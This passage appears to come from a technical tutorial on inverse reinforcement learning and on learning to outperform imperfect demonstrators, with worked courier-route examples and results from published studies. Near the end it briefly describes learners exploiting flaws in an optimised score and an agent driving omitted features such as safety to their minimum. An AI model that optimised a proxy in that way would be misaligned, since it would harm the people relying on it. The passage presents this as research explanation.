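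A longer task also gives the demonstrator more time to lose reward, which qualifies the point about long horizons. Someone who loses 0.2 at every step has a shortfall of 0.2/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ = 0.9 and 20 when γ = 0.99, above the respective thresholds of 1.5 and 10.5. The horizon is a greater obstacle when the demonstrator does a long task well except for a few serious mistakes.

A learner that does not meet the condition may still improve. If its policy is optimal for the inferred reward, the ε_Φ term is unnecessary, because that policy scores at least as well as π* on the inferred reward. The thresholds then fall to 1 and 10. Some errors in the reward also have no effect on behaviour. The courier's learner, for example, would choose A over B and C whether it inferred that a jolt was worth 2 minutes or 2.9.

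Nobody can verify the condition from demonstrations alone, because the shortfall, the reward error and ε_Φ all depend on the true reward. The condition is more useful for explaining what makes improvement hard. Brown and colleagues concluded from it that they should focus on making the inferred reward more accurate, which is the purpose of their ranking method, D-REX.

### The Stanford helicopter

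A remote-controlled helicopter that learned aerobatics at Stanford is one of the best-known cases of a machine outperforming its demonstrator. *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (Coates, Abbeel and Ng, 2008) introduced the method, and *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes it more fully. Unlike in IRL, the algorithm infers the flight path that the pilot intended, and the researchers then choose a reward that penalises departures from it.

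An expert pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers typically kept the best five or so flights. They treated each flight as an imperfect copy of a single hidden path, stretched or compressed in time. Because the flights ran at different speeds, simply averaging them would have mixed different stages of the manoeuvre and might have produced a path that no helicopter could fly. The algorithm alternated between estimating the hidden path from the aligned flights and realigning the flights with the new estimate. The path also had to fit a model of how the helicopter moves, which the team first built from 20 minutes of general flying and then refined for each manoeuvre. In the air, the controller kept recalculating its plan for the next two seconds.

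Some of the pilot's errors, unlike random noise, were likely to persist from one moment to the next, because the helicopter tended to drift slowly away from its starting position during aerobatics. Coates and colleagues added a separate drift term for each flight. They also gave the algorithm the kind of advice a novice pilot might get, that the helicopter should stay in place during flips, rolls and "tic-tocs". Without this advice, the algorithm might have treated the drift as part of the plan if all the flights had drifted in the same direction.

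In a tic-toc, the helicopter points its tail at the ground and rocks quickly back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. The team's repeated attempts to write a path for this by hand had all failed. The inferred path worked on the first flight, and Coates and colleagues report that it produced a significantly better tic-toc than the expert's demonstrations. According to Abbeel and colleagues, the pilot agreed that the controller flew better than the demonstrations. This is only one person's opinion, and the pilot had also built the team's helicopters, but it is relevant because the pilot knew what the demonstrations were meant to look like. In the recorded flights, the controller also generally followed the target path more consistently than the pilot did.

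The most precise numbers in the two papers compare the helicopter with earlier versions of itself. During in-place rolls, its position had a standard deviation of about 2.3 metres, compared with about 4.6 metres for the team's previous controller, which followed a hand-written path. In an airshow of many manoeuvres, the typical (root mean square) position error was 3.29 metres on the first autonomous flight. It fell to 1.75 metres after the team used data from the helicopter's flights to improve the model. These results show that the method and the extra data helped, but neither result compares the helicopter with the pilot.

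The improvement came from several sources. Combining flights removed some of the pilot's slips, the advice corrected the drift, and the controller executed the path more precisely. The researchers also added further outside information by selecting the better flights. They went further with a manoeuvre called "chaos", in which the helicopter flips in place while spinning rapidly around its vertical axis. The pilot demonstrated only the in-place flips, and the team redesigned the controller to follow them while the helicopter spun at a target rate of 320 degrees per second.

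### Routes in Google Maps

The Google Maps project, which inferred a reward function from 110 million trips, is a much larger test with a different comparison. Barnes and colleagues modelled the road network with about 200 million states. They took trips people made over two weeks with navigation switched on, removed those with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length, and set aside later trips for evaluation. The learned reward scores every road segment. When someone asks for directions, a fast search finds the route with the highest total score, so the system doesn't have to reproduce the random variation in drivers' choices.

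The main baseline was the fastest route, adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) measured success by how often the suggested route exactly matched the one the traveller took. The match rate rose from 42.8 to 49.6 percent for driving worldwide, and from 44.8 to 55.6 percent for two-wheelers such as scooters, which the researchers could test only in a smaller region. These are the 16 and 24 percent relative improvements mentioned earlier. Most of the benefit came from learning a detailed reward rather than from the new IRL algorithm, which was only 0.4 percent more accurate than the next-best IRL method for driving and 0.2 percent for two-wheelers.

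These gains are over Google's hand-designed system and do not show that the new routes are better than the drivers' own. Exact matching could not show that, because it treats the driver's route as the correct answer. A route that the driver would have preferred but had not thought of would count as a failure, and a perfect score would require reproducing every wrong turn in the evaluation data.

In one example from Nottingham, the drivers who gave the demonstrations had better information than the baseline used. Google's data marked a road as private property because it had a gate, so Maps sent people on a long, narrow detour. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers regularly went through it. The IRL system learned a large positive reward for that stretch of road and began to recommend it. A visitor who didn't know about the gate could then get the route that better-informed drivers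 take, which might well be better than the one the visitor would have chosen. The match rate doesn't measure this benefit. Barnes reports that the model also did well in live experiments with Maps users, but gives no figures.

Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the demonstrated routes limits what IRL can achieve. Even after considerable effort to remove noisy and suboptimal trips, they expect the system to learn some rewards that do not reflect what travellers want.

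## Reward functions that behaviour cannot tell apart

Better data alone would not reveal what the Google Maps drivers wanted. Even with unlimited recordings of a demonstrator who makes no mistakes, or only random ones, many reward functions would explain the behaviour equally well. Some of them differ only in their units, but others would lead to very different behaviour if a road closed.

### Rewards that always fit

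If a learner assumes only that the demonstrator is optimal, it can never rule out a reward of zero everywhere. Assuming Boltzmann rationality instead usually lets it do so, because a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with that reward would choose every action equally often.

Changing the units of reward also makes no difference to the best policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent whose rewards in four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and in every environment both sets of rewards have the same optimal policies. Subtracting a constant is harmless here because the agent never stops collecting rewards, but it can matter when a task ends. If a courier loses one point a minute until the parcel arrives, adding two points a minute would make the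 longest route the best.

Potential shaping is a less obvious change. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and define a new reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this idea to a 1999 paper by Ng and others, which proved that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The proof is short. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra return is

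(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens all along the path. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first of these terms shrinks to zero as T grows, because γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Therefore

G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

Every policy that starts in s₀ loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

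For example, suppose the potential of each place is minus its distance in kilometres from the courier's destination, and there is no discounting. The courier then gains a point for each kilometre closer and loses one for each kilometre further away. Without that penalty, the courier could collect points forever by repeatedly driving away and coming back. If the depot is 10 kilometres from the destination, every trip gains 10 points, whatever detours it includes, so the returns from trips A, B and C rise from −36, −38 and −40 to −26, −28 and −30. The cancellation works without discounting because all the trips start and end at the same places.

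Because each state has its own potential, this leaves a great deal undetermined. Consider a demonstrator who maximises reward plus the entropy of their choices, with equal weight on each. For such a demonstrator, log π(a | s) equals the value of taking action a minus the value of the state, V(s). The value of taking the action is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

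The recordings reveal π, but any choice of V gives a reward that fits. A single expert therefore leaves one number free for each state, as Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) point out in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For a town with 1,000 junctions, that means 1,000 free numbers. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises that more data from the same expert does not help. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite lists of states to much more general spaces, including continuous ones. In these spaces, the reward can also take any value in situations the expert never reaches.

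### When the usual road closes

Suppose the courier can take the usual road to the address in 20 minutes, take a back road in 30, or stay at the depot. The courier loses one point for each minute of driving. The table compares three possible rewards of 50 points: one for arriving at the address, one for driving the length of the usual road, and one for driving the length of either road.

| Choice | Arriving | Usual road | Either road |
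|---|---|---|---|
| Usual road, open | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Back road | 20 | −30 | 20 |
| Stay at the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usual road, closed at the far end | −20 | 30 | 30 |

While the usual road is open, it is the best choice under all three rewards, so a learner could use any of them. Then workers put a barrier across the far end of the road, just short of the address. If the reward is for arriving, the best choice is now the back road. Under the other two rewards, the best choice is still to drive up to the barrier, even though the parcel is not delivered.

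The courier's occasional mistakes would help separate some of these explanations. With β = 0.1 and the road open, a Boltzmann-rational courier who cares about arriving would take the back road on 26 percent of days, while one who cares about the usual road would take it on only 0.2 percent. But watching the courier while the road is open could never separate "arriving" from "either road", because every choice has the same value under both.

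Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which rewards cannot be told apart from the behaviour of each kind of demonstrator. For Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising demonstrators, two rewards produce identical behaviour if and only if one can be turned into the other by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. It can also give any reward to outcomes that never happen. "Arriving" and "either road" differ in this way, since they assign different rewards only to driving a road and failing to arrive.

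Neither change affects the ranking of policies in the original environment, so a learner with a correct model of such a demonstrator can use any compatible reward there and still rank every policy correctly. An optimal demonstrator reveals less. The compatible rewards must agree on the best actions but can rank everything else differently, as "arriving" and "usual road" do with the back road and the depot. They are only certain to agree on the best actions if the demonstrator takes each optimal action at least some of the time. If someone always picks the same one of two equally good actions, the learner can't tell whether the other is just as good or worse.

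These guarantees fail when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities differ in even one state, some rewards that fit the demonstrations perfectly give the wrong optimal policies in the new environment. This applies to all three kinds of demonstrator. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank policies the same way, to a maximum of 1. Two rewards that fit the demonstrations perfectly can be a distance of 1 apart.

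A tiny change can do this because the hidden rewards can be very large. Suppose an action leads to one of two junctions with equal probability. Adding 1,000 points to the first outcome and subtracting 1,000 from the second doesn't change the action's expected reward. But if the probabilities shift to 51 and 49 percent, the same adjustment raises the expected reward by 20 points, which could outweigh everything the courier cares about.

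Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem, because potential shaping cancels only at the discount factor used to construct it. If a state has a potential of 1,000 and γ rises from 0.9 to 0.91, each visit to that state after the first time step adds an uncancelled penalty of 10 points, before discounting.

Potential shaping alone would still leave the optimal policy unchanged after a road closure, because the shaping terms cancel along any path. But many learners store one reward for each state and action, averaged over the possible next states. This averaging builds the old transition probabilities into the shaping terms, so the terms no longer cancel when the roads change.

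These worst-case results allow for enormous cancelling rewards that few designers would consider plausible. They rule out a general guarantee of transfer, but transfer can still succeed, as it did for the simulated ant that lost the use of two legs. Restricting the form of the reward can make it easier to identify. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, a reward that depends only on the current state can be determined up to a constant if the transitions meet a certain condition. Rolland and colleagues show that limiting the reward to a short list of features also helps. But if the demonstrator's reward does not fit the restriction, the learner will confidently identify the wrong reward.

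### Watching the same person in different places

The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function that fits the observed behaviour under a stated assumption about how good that behaviour is. If the demonstrator is assumed to be optimal, the set consists of the solutions to Ng and Russell's linear inequalities. A weaker assumption usually gives a larger set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, list several versions of the set, including one for a demonstrator whose expected return is within a known amount of the best possible.

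If the courier always drives route A, the feasible set is every pair of penalties with j ≤ 3m, where m is the penalty for a minute and j the penalty for a jolt. In another town, the same courier always chooses a smoother route that takes 23 minutes with 4 jolts over one that takes 20 minutes with 6 jolts. This adds the condition j ≥ 1.5m. Together, the two conditions imply that neither m nor j is negative. If the courier cares about either feature, a jolt must be as bad as 1.5 to 3 extra minutes.

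On a graph of m against j, the remaining set is a wedge with its tip at zero. Amin and Singh call the zero reward and changes of scale *representational* ambiguity, which no experiment can remove. The zero reward is the tip of the wedge, and changing a reward's scale moves it along a straight line from the tip. The width of the wedge is *experimental* ambiguity, which further observations can reduce. If the courier refused to spend five extra minutes to avoid two jolts, the upper limit would fall from 3 to 2.5 minutes per jolt.

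Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can design any environment needs few experiments if each one reveals the agent's choice in every state. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose which state in each pair to stay in. Each round halves the candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The odds at which the agent would switch give the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, about 27 experiments are enough.

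Real experimenters have much less control. In a simulated maze of 100 squares, Amin and Singh could change only the walls. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. For the best method that used a single maze, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5 points. Amin and Singh therefore propose choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible. They prove that this simple strategy needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible one.

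A learner that can't design environments may still be able to watch several experts who share the same reward. Rolland and colleagues study entropy-maximising experts who face different transition probabilities or have different discount factors. Each expert gives an equation like the one for r(s, a) above, with its own unknown V. With two experts, the learner can set the two expressions for the shared reward equal for every state and action. If there are 1,000 states, these equations contain 2,000 unknown values. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the equations leave one degree of freedom among those values, and the learner can check this from the transition probabilities and discount factors alone. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) shows that demonstrations from several imperfect people can also narrow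 the set of possible rewards.

Some preferences cannot be inferred from behaviour, however many experts the learner watches. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments that contain a variable nobody can influence, such as the weather. A courier may love or hate rain, but if no action changes the chance of rain, this preference does not affect which route they choose. Not knowing the preference would matter only for a system that could change the weather.

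### Why one guess is riskier than a copy

According to Lazzati and Metelli, most reward-learning methods pick one reward from the feasible set and optimise it as if it were the true one. They use many different rules to pick it. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses assumptions about sparsity and rank, which favour rewards with a simple structure. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule. Whichever rule is used, the demonstrator's reward may be a different member of the set.

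Suppose another courier always drives C, which takes 36 minutes with 2 jolts, and that the penalty for each minute is one point. The choice of C over A and B shows that the penalty for a jolt is at least 3 points, but sets no upper limit, so 4 and 40 fit equally well. Then a new route opens that takes 60 minutes with no jolts. If the penalty for a jolt is 40, C's total penalty is 116 points and the new route saves 56. If it is 4, C's total is only 44 and the new route is 16 points worse. A learner that guesses 40 and optimises will take the new route, and will do worse than the courier did on C if the true penalty is 4. A learner that copies the courier and keeps driving C will get the same score as the courier in either case.

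The same holds for any reward that is a weighted sum of features. Abbeel and Ng's bound implies that a policy that exactly matches the expert's feature expectations gets the same return as the expert, whatever the true weights are. Optimising guessed weights tends to move the feature expectations away from the expert's, in whatever direction those weights favour. A planner that can search more options can move further from the demonstrations, and can lose more return if the weights are wrong. Copying is safe only while the copy is accurate and the demonstrated behaviour still works. If C closes, the learner has to rely on some view of what the courier wanted.

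### Hedging across plausible rewards

A learner can look for a policy that does reasonably well under many possible rewards instead of picking one. One approach is to minimise the largest possible error. Lazzati and Metelli illustrate this with a simulated agent called Alice, whose preference for one policy over another had a true strength of 0.39. Using the rewards that fitted six pieces of her feedback, estimates of that strength ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback did not establish even which policy she preferred. The midpoint, 0.2, could be wrong by at most 0.82, while an estimate from an arbitrary reward in the set could be wrong by up to 1.64.

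Preparing for the worst case can make a learner too cautious. Ramachandran and Amir's method instead plans for the average of the plausible rewards, which depends on the prior. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show that even a prior that looks neutral can be biased, because if all rewards between −1 and 1 are equally likely, some policies are more likely than others to be optimal. They propose priors without this bias and derive a formula for the resulting average reward.

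Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the two approaches in a method called BROIL. It starts from a probability for each plausible reward and looks for the policy that maximises

λ × E[ψ] + (1 − λ) × CVaR_α[ψ]

Here ψ measures how well the policy does under a given reward, and can be the policy's return or its margin over the demonstrator. E[ψ] is the average of ψ over all plausible rewards, while CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average over only the worst ones, which are the worst 10 percent when α = 0.9. A designer sets λ between 0, where only CVaR counts, and 1, where only E[ψ] counts.

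In the courier example, suppose the learner gives equal probability to a penalty of 4 points per jolt and a penalty of 40. The new route's margin over the courier's is then −16 or +56 points, with an average of +20. Its average over the worst 10 percent is −16. The new route therefore scores 20λ − 16(1 − λ), or 36λ − 16, while copying the courier scores 0. The learner switches routes only if λ is above about 0.44. Below that, it copies the courier and gives up 20 points of expected return.

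The choice of ψ also affects the policy. In one test, Brown and colleagues used a grid of white and red cells and a single demonstration that stayed on white. The demonstration did not show what to do in a corner from which the shortest way out crossed red cells. When ψ was the margin over the demonstrator, a cautious BROIL policy avoided red completely. When ψ was the return, even the most cautious policy crossed a red cell, because white cells might also be costly and the detour crossed more of them. In a test on machine maintenance, the policy for the average reward never replaced worn parts, while the more cautious policies sometimes did. Brown and colleagues describe the resulting loss of average return as small.

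BROIL needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) removed these requirements with PG-BROIL, which improves a policy by trial and error. In one navigation test, crossing a patch of uncertain ground was worth 5 points on average but had a 5 percent chance of losing 500. With a high λ, the simulated robot went straight across, and with a low λ it took a longer path around. Training became unstable near λ = 0, the most cautious setting, and the resulting policy had a lower average return and a worse CVaR than the policy for λ = 0.2.

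Javed and colleagues also compared PG-BROIL with other methods when there was little evidence about the reward. One simulated robot had to collect rubbish without entering a grey border, and a robot arm had to reach a target that sometimes lay behind a region of unknown value. The first task used three pairs of demonstrations ranked by people, and the second used five ranked pairs. The numbers are averages per run.

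| Method | Rubbish collected | Steps in grey border | Arm: steps in unknown region | Arm: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| Optimise the best-fitting reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Optimise the average reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

Optimising the best-fitting reward did worse than cloning on three of the four measures. None of the arm's demonstrations had entered the unknown region, so the region's weight in the reward could be anything from −1 to +1. The best-fitting reward happened to give it a positive weight, and the arm often entered the region. PG-BROIL also took account of rewards in which the region was harmful, and with it the arm mostly stayed out. The size of PG-BROIL's advantage is uncertain because results varied widely between runs and, for the rubbish task, Javed and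 colleagues reported results for the most successful λ.

PG-BROIL could avoid the unknown region only because the region was on its list of features. Hedging gives no protection from a hazard that is missing from every reward function the learner considers. It also gives no protection when a demonstrator's systematic mistakes have led the learner to rule out the true reward.

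## Using knowledge of which features are good or bad

The hedging methods need a list of plausible rewards and a probability for each. A designer may have neither, but may still know whether each feature is good or bad. Anyone who sends a fragile parcel knows that fewer minutes and fewer jolts are better, other things being equal, even if they don't know how many minutes a jolt is worth. This knowledge rules out strange inferences, such as that the courier likes jolts. It can also be enough to guarantee an improvement on the demonstrator without working out the weights.

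### A game against the worst possible weights

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the problem as a game between two players. The learner chooses a policy. An imaginary opponent then chooses the weights that make this policy look as bad as possible next to the expert's. The opponent's weights have to add up to 1 and can't be negative, which is how the knowledge of direction enters. Every feature must be written so that more of it is better, so the courier's features become minus the minutes and minus the jolts. The value of the game is

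v* = max over ψ, min over w, of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E]

Here μ(ψ) and μ_E are the feature expectations of the learner and the expert, and ψ is a mixed policy, which picks one of several fixed policies at random before each run.

The courier's average trip took 30 minutes and had 4 jolts. Route E takes 24 minutes with 2 jolts, so its gain over the average trip is 6w₁ + 2w₂, where w₁ is the weight on minutes and w₂ the weight on jolts. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on jolts, and E still gains 2. Route D takes 25 minutes with 5 jolts, so its gain is 5w₁ − w₂, which is a loss of 1 if all the weight is on jolts. D is also better than the average trip by the courier's true standard, but a learner that knows only that minutes and jolts are bad can't be sure of that.

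If E is available, v* is 2, because no route has fewer than 2 jolts. Without E, the learner can guarantee a small gain by driving D on four days out of seven and C on the other three. This averages 29.7 minutes and 3.7 jolts, an improvement of about 0.29 on each feature. However, the mixture has an average true cost of 37.1, which is worse than the 35 from driving D every day. If A, B and C are the only routes, v* is zero, because any mixture that gains on one feature loses on the other.

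The value can never be negative, however bad the expert is. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of such a game is the same whichever player commits first. If the opponent commits to the weights first, the learner can plan the best policy for those weights, and that policy is at least as good as the expert's.

Solving the game directly is impractical because there are so many policies. Syed and Schapire's algorithm, MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning), approximates the solution in rounds:

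1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Compute the best policy for the current weights.
3. Compare that policy's feature expectations with the expert's.
4. Shrink every weight, but shrink it most for the features on which the policy did best relative to the expert. Then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
5. Go back to step 2. After T rounds, return a mixture that uses each of the T policies equally often.

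In step 4, the algorithm multiplies the weight on feature i by β^G, where

G = ((1 − γ)(μᵢ − μ_E,ᵢ) + 2) / 4 and β = 1 / (1 + √(2 ln k / T))

The features lie between −1 and 1, so G lies between 0 and 1. With k = 2 features and T = 100 rounds, β is about 0.89, so each round shrinks a weight by at most 11 percent before rescaling.

If the courier's learner runs this with routes A to D, it chooses the faster routes in the early rounds. These have more jolts than the courier's average, so weight moves from minutes to jolts. Once jolts have more than 79 percent of the weight, C becomes the best route, and because C is slow, weight starts to move back. The learner then alternates between D and C, and over many rounds the ratio of D to C approaches four to three.

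With enough recordings and enough rounds, the mixture satisfies, with high probability,

V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε

V(π_E) is the expert's expected return and ε is a tolerance that the designer sets. Unlike Abbeel and Ng's two-sided bound, this one has no upper limit. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so 1,000 features need three times as many rounds as 10.

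Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on a simulated three-lane motorway. The features rewarded speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
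| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Abbeel and Ng, from fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng, from bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

For the last row, Syed and Schapire set the expert's feature totals to zero, and the algorithm looked for the policy with the best worst-case return. It learned to drive as fast as it could without risking a collision. The results are the same as with the bad expert, so the bad expert's demonstrations seem to have added nothing, and the improvement came from the designers' knowledge of the signs. Syed and Schapire acknowledge that when v* is above zero, the policy to some extent ignores the expert.

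MWAL drove more dangerously with the fast expert's demonstrations than with none. An opponent can put all the weight on speed, so a policy that is never worse than this expert must also drive at top speed, and at that speed MWAL still hit a car every two seconds. "Better" here means better according to the designers' judgment of which features are good or bad. The bad expert was trying to hit cars, so MWAL did worse by that driver's own standard.

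### Beating each demonstration

An average is a poor target when some demonstrations are much worse than others. If the courier once got lost and took 60 minutes with 9 jolts, the average of the four trips would be 37.5 minutes and 5.25 jolts. Trip B, an ordinary trip, would then beat the average on both features. A very bad trip also distorts maximum entropy IRL, which gives such a trip almost no probability unless the weights are small. One such trip therefore pushes the learner towards inferring that the courier hardly cares about either feature.

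Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, aim to Pareto dominate every demonstration separately. (Brian Ziebart was also the first author of the 2008 maximum entropy paper.) Because this is often impossible, they minimise how far the learner falls short of it, a quantity they call *subdominance*. For a learner's path ξ, a demonstration ξ̃ and a feature k, it is

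subdomₖ(ξ, ξ̃) = max(0, αₖ(fₖ(ξ) − fₖ(ξ̃)) + βₖ)

Lower values of the features fₖ are now better. The slope αₖ sets how fast the penalty grows as the learner does worse on that feature, and βₖ sets a safety margin. Ziebart and colleagues fix βₖ at 1 and learn the slopes from the data. The penalty then has a hinge shape, falling to zero once the learner beats the demonstration by 1/αₖ and staying there. The total penalty for a demonstration is either the sum over the features or the largest single one.

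With both slopes set to 1, the learner has to beat the courier by at least one minute and one jolt to avoid a penalty. In the table, the first number in each sum is for minutes and the second is for jolts.

| Demonstration | Penalty for route E (24, 2) | Penalty for route D (25, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A (24, 6) | 1 + 0 | 2 + 0 |
| B (30, 4) | 0 + 0 | 0 + 2 |
| C (36, 2) | 0 + 1 | 0 + 4 |
| Lost trip (60, 9) | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
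| Total | 2 | 8 |

Both routes beat the lost trip by more than the margin, so it adds nothing to either total, and deleting it would not change the choice of E. Poor demonstrations like this one have no effect on the result, so nobody needs to identify them. Only the demonstrations that the learner fails to beat by the margin, or barely does, still affect the result. Ziebart and colleagues call these support vectors, a term from an older classification method.

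Subdominance is closely related to Syed and Schapire's game. If the margin is zero, the summed subdominance for a demonstration equals the most the learner could lose to it when each weight can be anything from 0 to αₖ. Unlike in that game, the opponent can choose new weights for every demonstration. If the courier was in a hurry on Monday and worried about the parcel on Tuesday, a route that dominated both trips would be at least as good by both standards.

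Counting the support vectors also lets us estimate how often the learner will dominate new demonstrations. If 40 of 200 training demonstrations are support vectors, the learner should on average dominate at least 80 percent of new demonstrations from the same source. This is because removing any one of the other 160 would leave the learned behaviour unchanged, and that behaviour would still dominate the removed demonstration.

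The algorithm starts with some cost weights and computes the best path under them. It then identifies the support vectors, adjusts the slopes, raises the weights on features where the path falls short, and repeats. It therefore infers a reward function, but evaluates the weights by whether the resulting path beats the demonstrations, not by how well the weights explain the demonstrations.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on moving a computer cursor to a target. Twenty people each completed 300 pointing tasks, 200 for training and 100 for testing. The six features were squared position, velocity and acceleration, each measured along the line to the target and at right angles to it. The learned paths dominated 78 percent of the test demonstrations, compared with 50 percent for the best paths under the weights from maximum entropy IRL.

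Maximum entropy IRL improved when the researchers removed the slowest recordings from its training data, but never got above 72 percent. The same cleaning gradually made subdominance minimisation worse, because it removed support vectors that resembled the test data. Maximum entropy IRL was ahead once at least 70 percent of the training recordings were gone. When they cleaned the test data in the same way, subdominance minimisation stayed ahead throughout.

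This is good evidence that the method works with uneven human data. However, the score is the share of demonstrations dominated on six features that the researchers chose, and only one of the two methods was trained to maximise it. The researchers did not ask the participants which cursor movements they preferred.

### Demonstrations as acceptable behaviour

The 2022 algorithm has to solve for the best path each time the weights change, which is impractical in many realistic tasks. Shah and colleagues remove this step and train a policy directly on subdominance. They treat demonstrators as satisficers, so they assume only that each demonstration's cost was below some threshold the demonstrator found acceptable. For example, a novice who lands a simulated spacecraft slowly and jerkily may be satisfied just to have avoided a crash. The learner doesn't try to infer the threshold or the weights.

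MinSubFI runs the current policy on the task, adds up the features of each attempt, and calculates the attempt's subdominance against the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then makes the actions from low-subdominance attempts more likely. This process doesn't estimate what the demonstrator wants, but the policy still optimises a number and can exploit flaws in it. One variant compares short stretches of behaviour, so it can learn from a good stretch of an otherwise poor demonstration.

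Shah and colleagues tested MinSubFI on five standard simulated tasks, using 100 demonstrations per task from deliberately mediocre policies. They also collected landings by non-experts using a game controller. The table gives average returns under the true reward, which was hidden from the learners. The MinSubFI column shows results for the main version, which trains by acting in the environment.

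| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | MinSubFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 116 | 194 | 70 | 200 | 198 |
| Lunar lander | 113 | 284 | 164 | 256 | 268 |
| One-legged hopper | 858 | 3,441 | 671 | 601 | 1,470 |
| Running "half-cheetah" | 686 | 1,483 | 1,283 | 1,595 | 1,591 |
| Two-legged walker | 891 | 4,293 | 526 | 489 | 1,688 |
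| Lunar lander, human data | 173 | 303 | −75 | −254 | 193 |

MinSubFI beat the average demonstration on every task, unlike cloning and GAIL. It beat the best demonstration only on the pole and the half-cheetah. On the hopper, a method that also used rankings of the demonstrations did much better, scoring 2,657. On the human data, which were the hardest to learn from, only MinSubFI's main version beat the human average, and the variant that compared short stretches scored 6.

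Shah and colleagues also compared how often each policy dominated a demonstration with how often one random demonstration dominated another. MinSubFI's ratio was above 1 on all five simulated tasks, from 1.03 on the lunar lander to 2.64 on the pole. The absolute rates could still be low, since one random demonstration may seldom dominate another.

### Choosing the features and their signs

All of these methods rely on someone to list the features and say whether each one is good or bad. For the courier, the two obvious features, minutes of driving and jolts, are not enough. A courier who never leaves the depot has none of either, so staying put dominates every recorded trip. Delivering the parcel must also be a feature, or a condition that every route must meet.

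Shah and colleagues ran into the same problem when they started training from a random policy. They explain it with a task in which the agent receives a penalty of 10 for every step until it succeeds. A demonstration that succeeds after four steps has a total penalty of 40, and one that succeeds after six steps has a total of 60. An attempt that fails after three steps has a total of only 30, so the agent learns to fail quickly. They fix this by adding a fixed penalty for every step missing from a short attempt, up to a set length. This works only because the designers noticed the problem and knew that stopping early was bad.

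A missing feature, like the toll in the earlier example, can be harder to notice than a parcel that never arrives. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models an agent that increases a score based on only some of the things that matter, by shifting resources towards them. It proves that if this process settles, everything the score leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. The result depends on that model of shared resources, and an omitted feature such as safety does not always compete with a listed one such as speed. When they do compete, the learner has no incentive to be as careful as the demonstrator was.

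The game's guarantee allows for such errors, and the allowance can be large. Let ε_R be the largest gap in any state between the true reward and the closest reward that the listed features and signs can express. The tolerance ε must then exceed 2ε_R/(1 − γ), which is 10 when ε_R = 0.05 and γ = 0.99. If v* is below 10, the learner could do worse than the expert without violating the guarantee.

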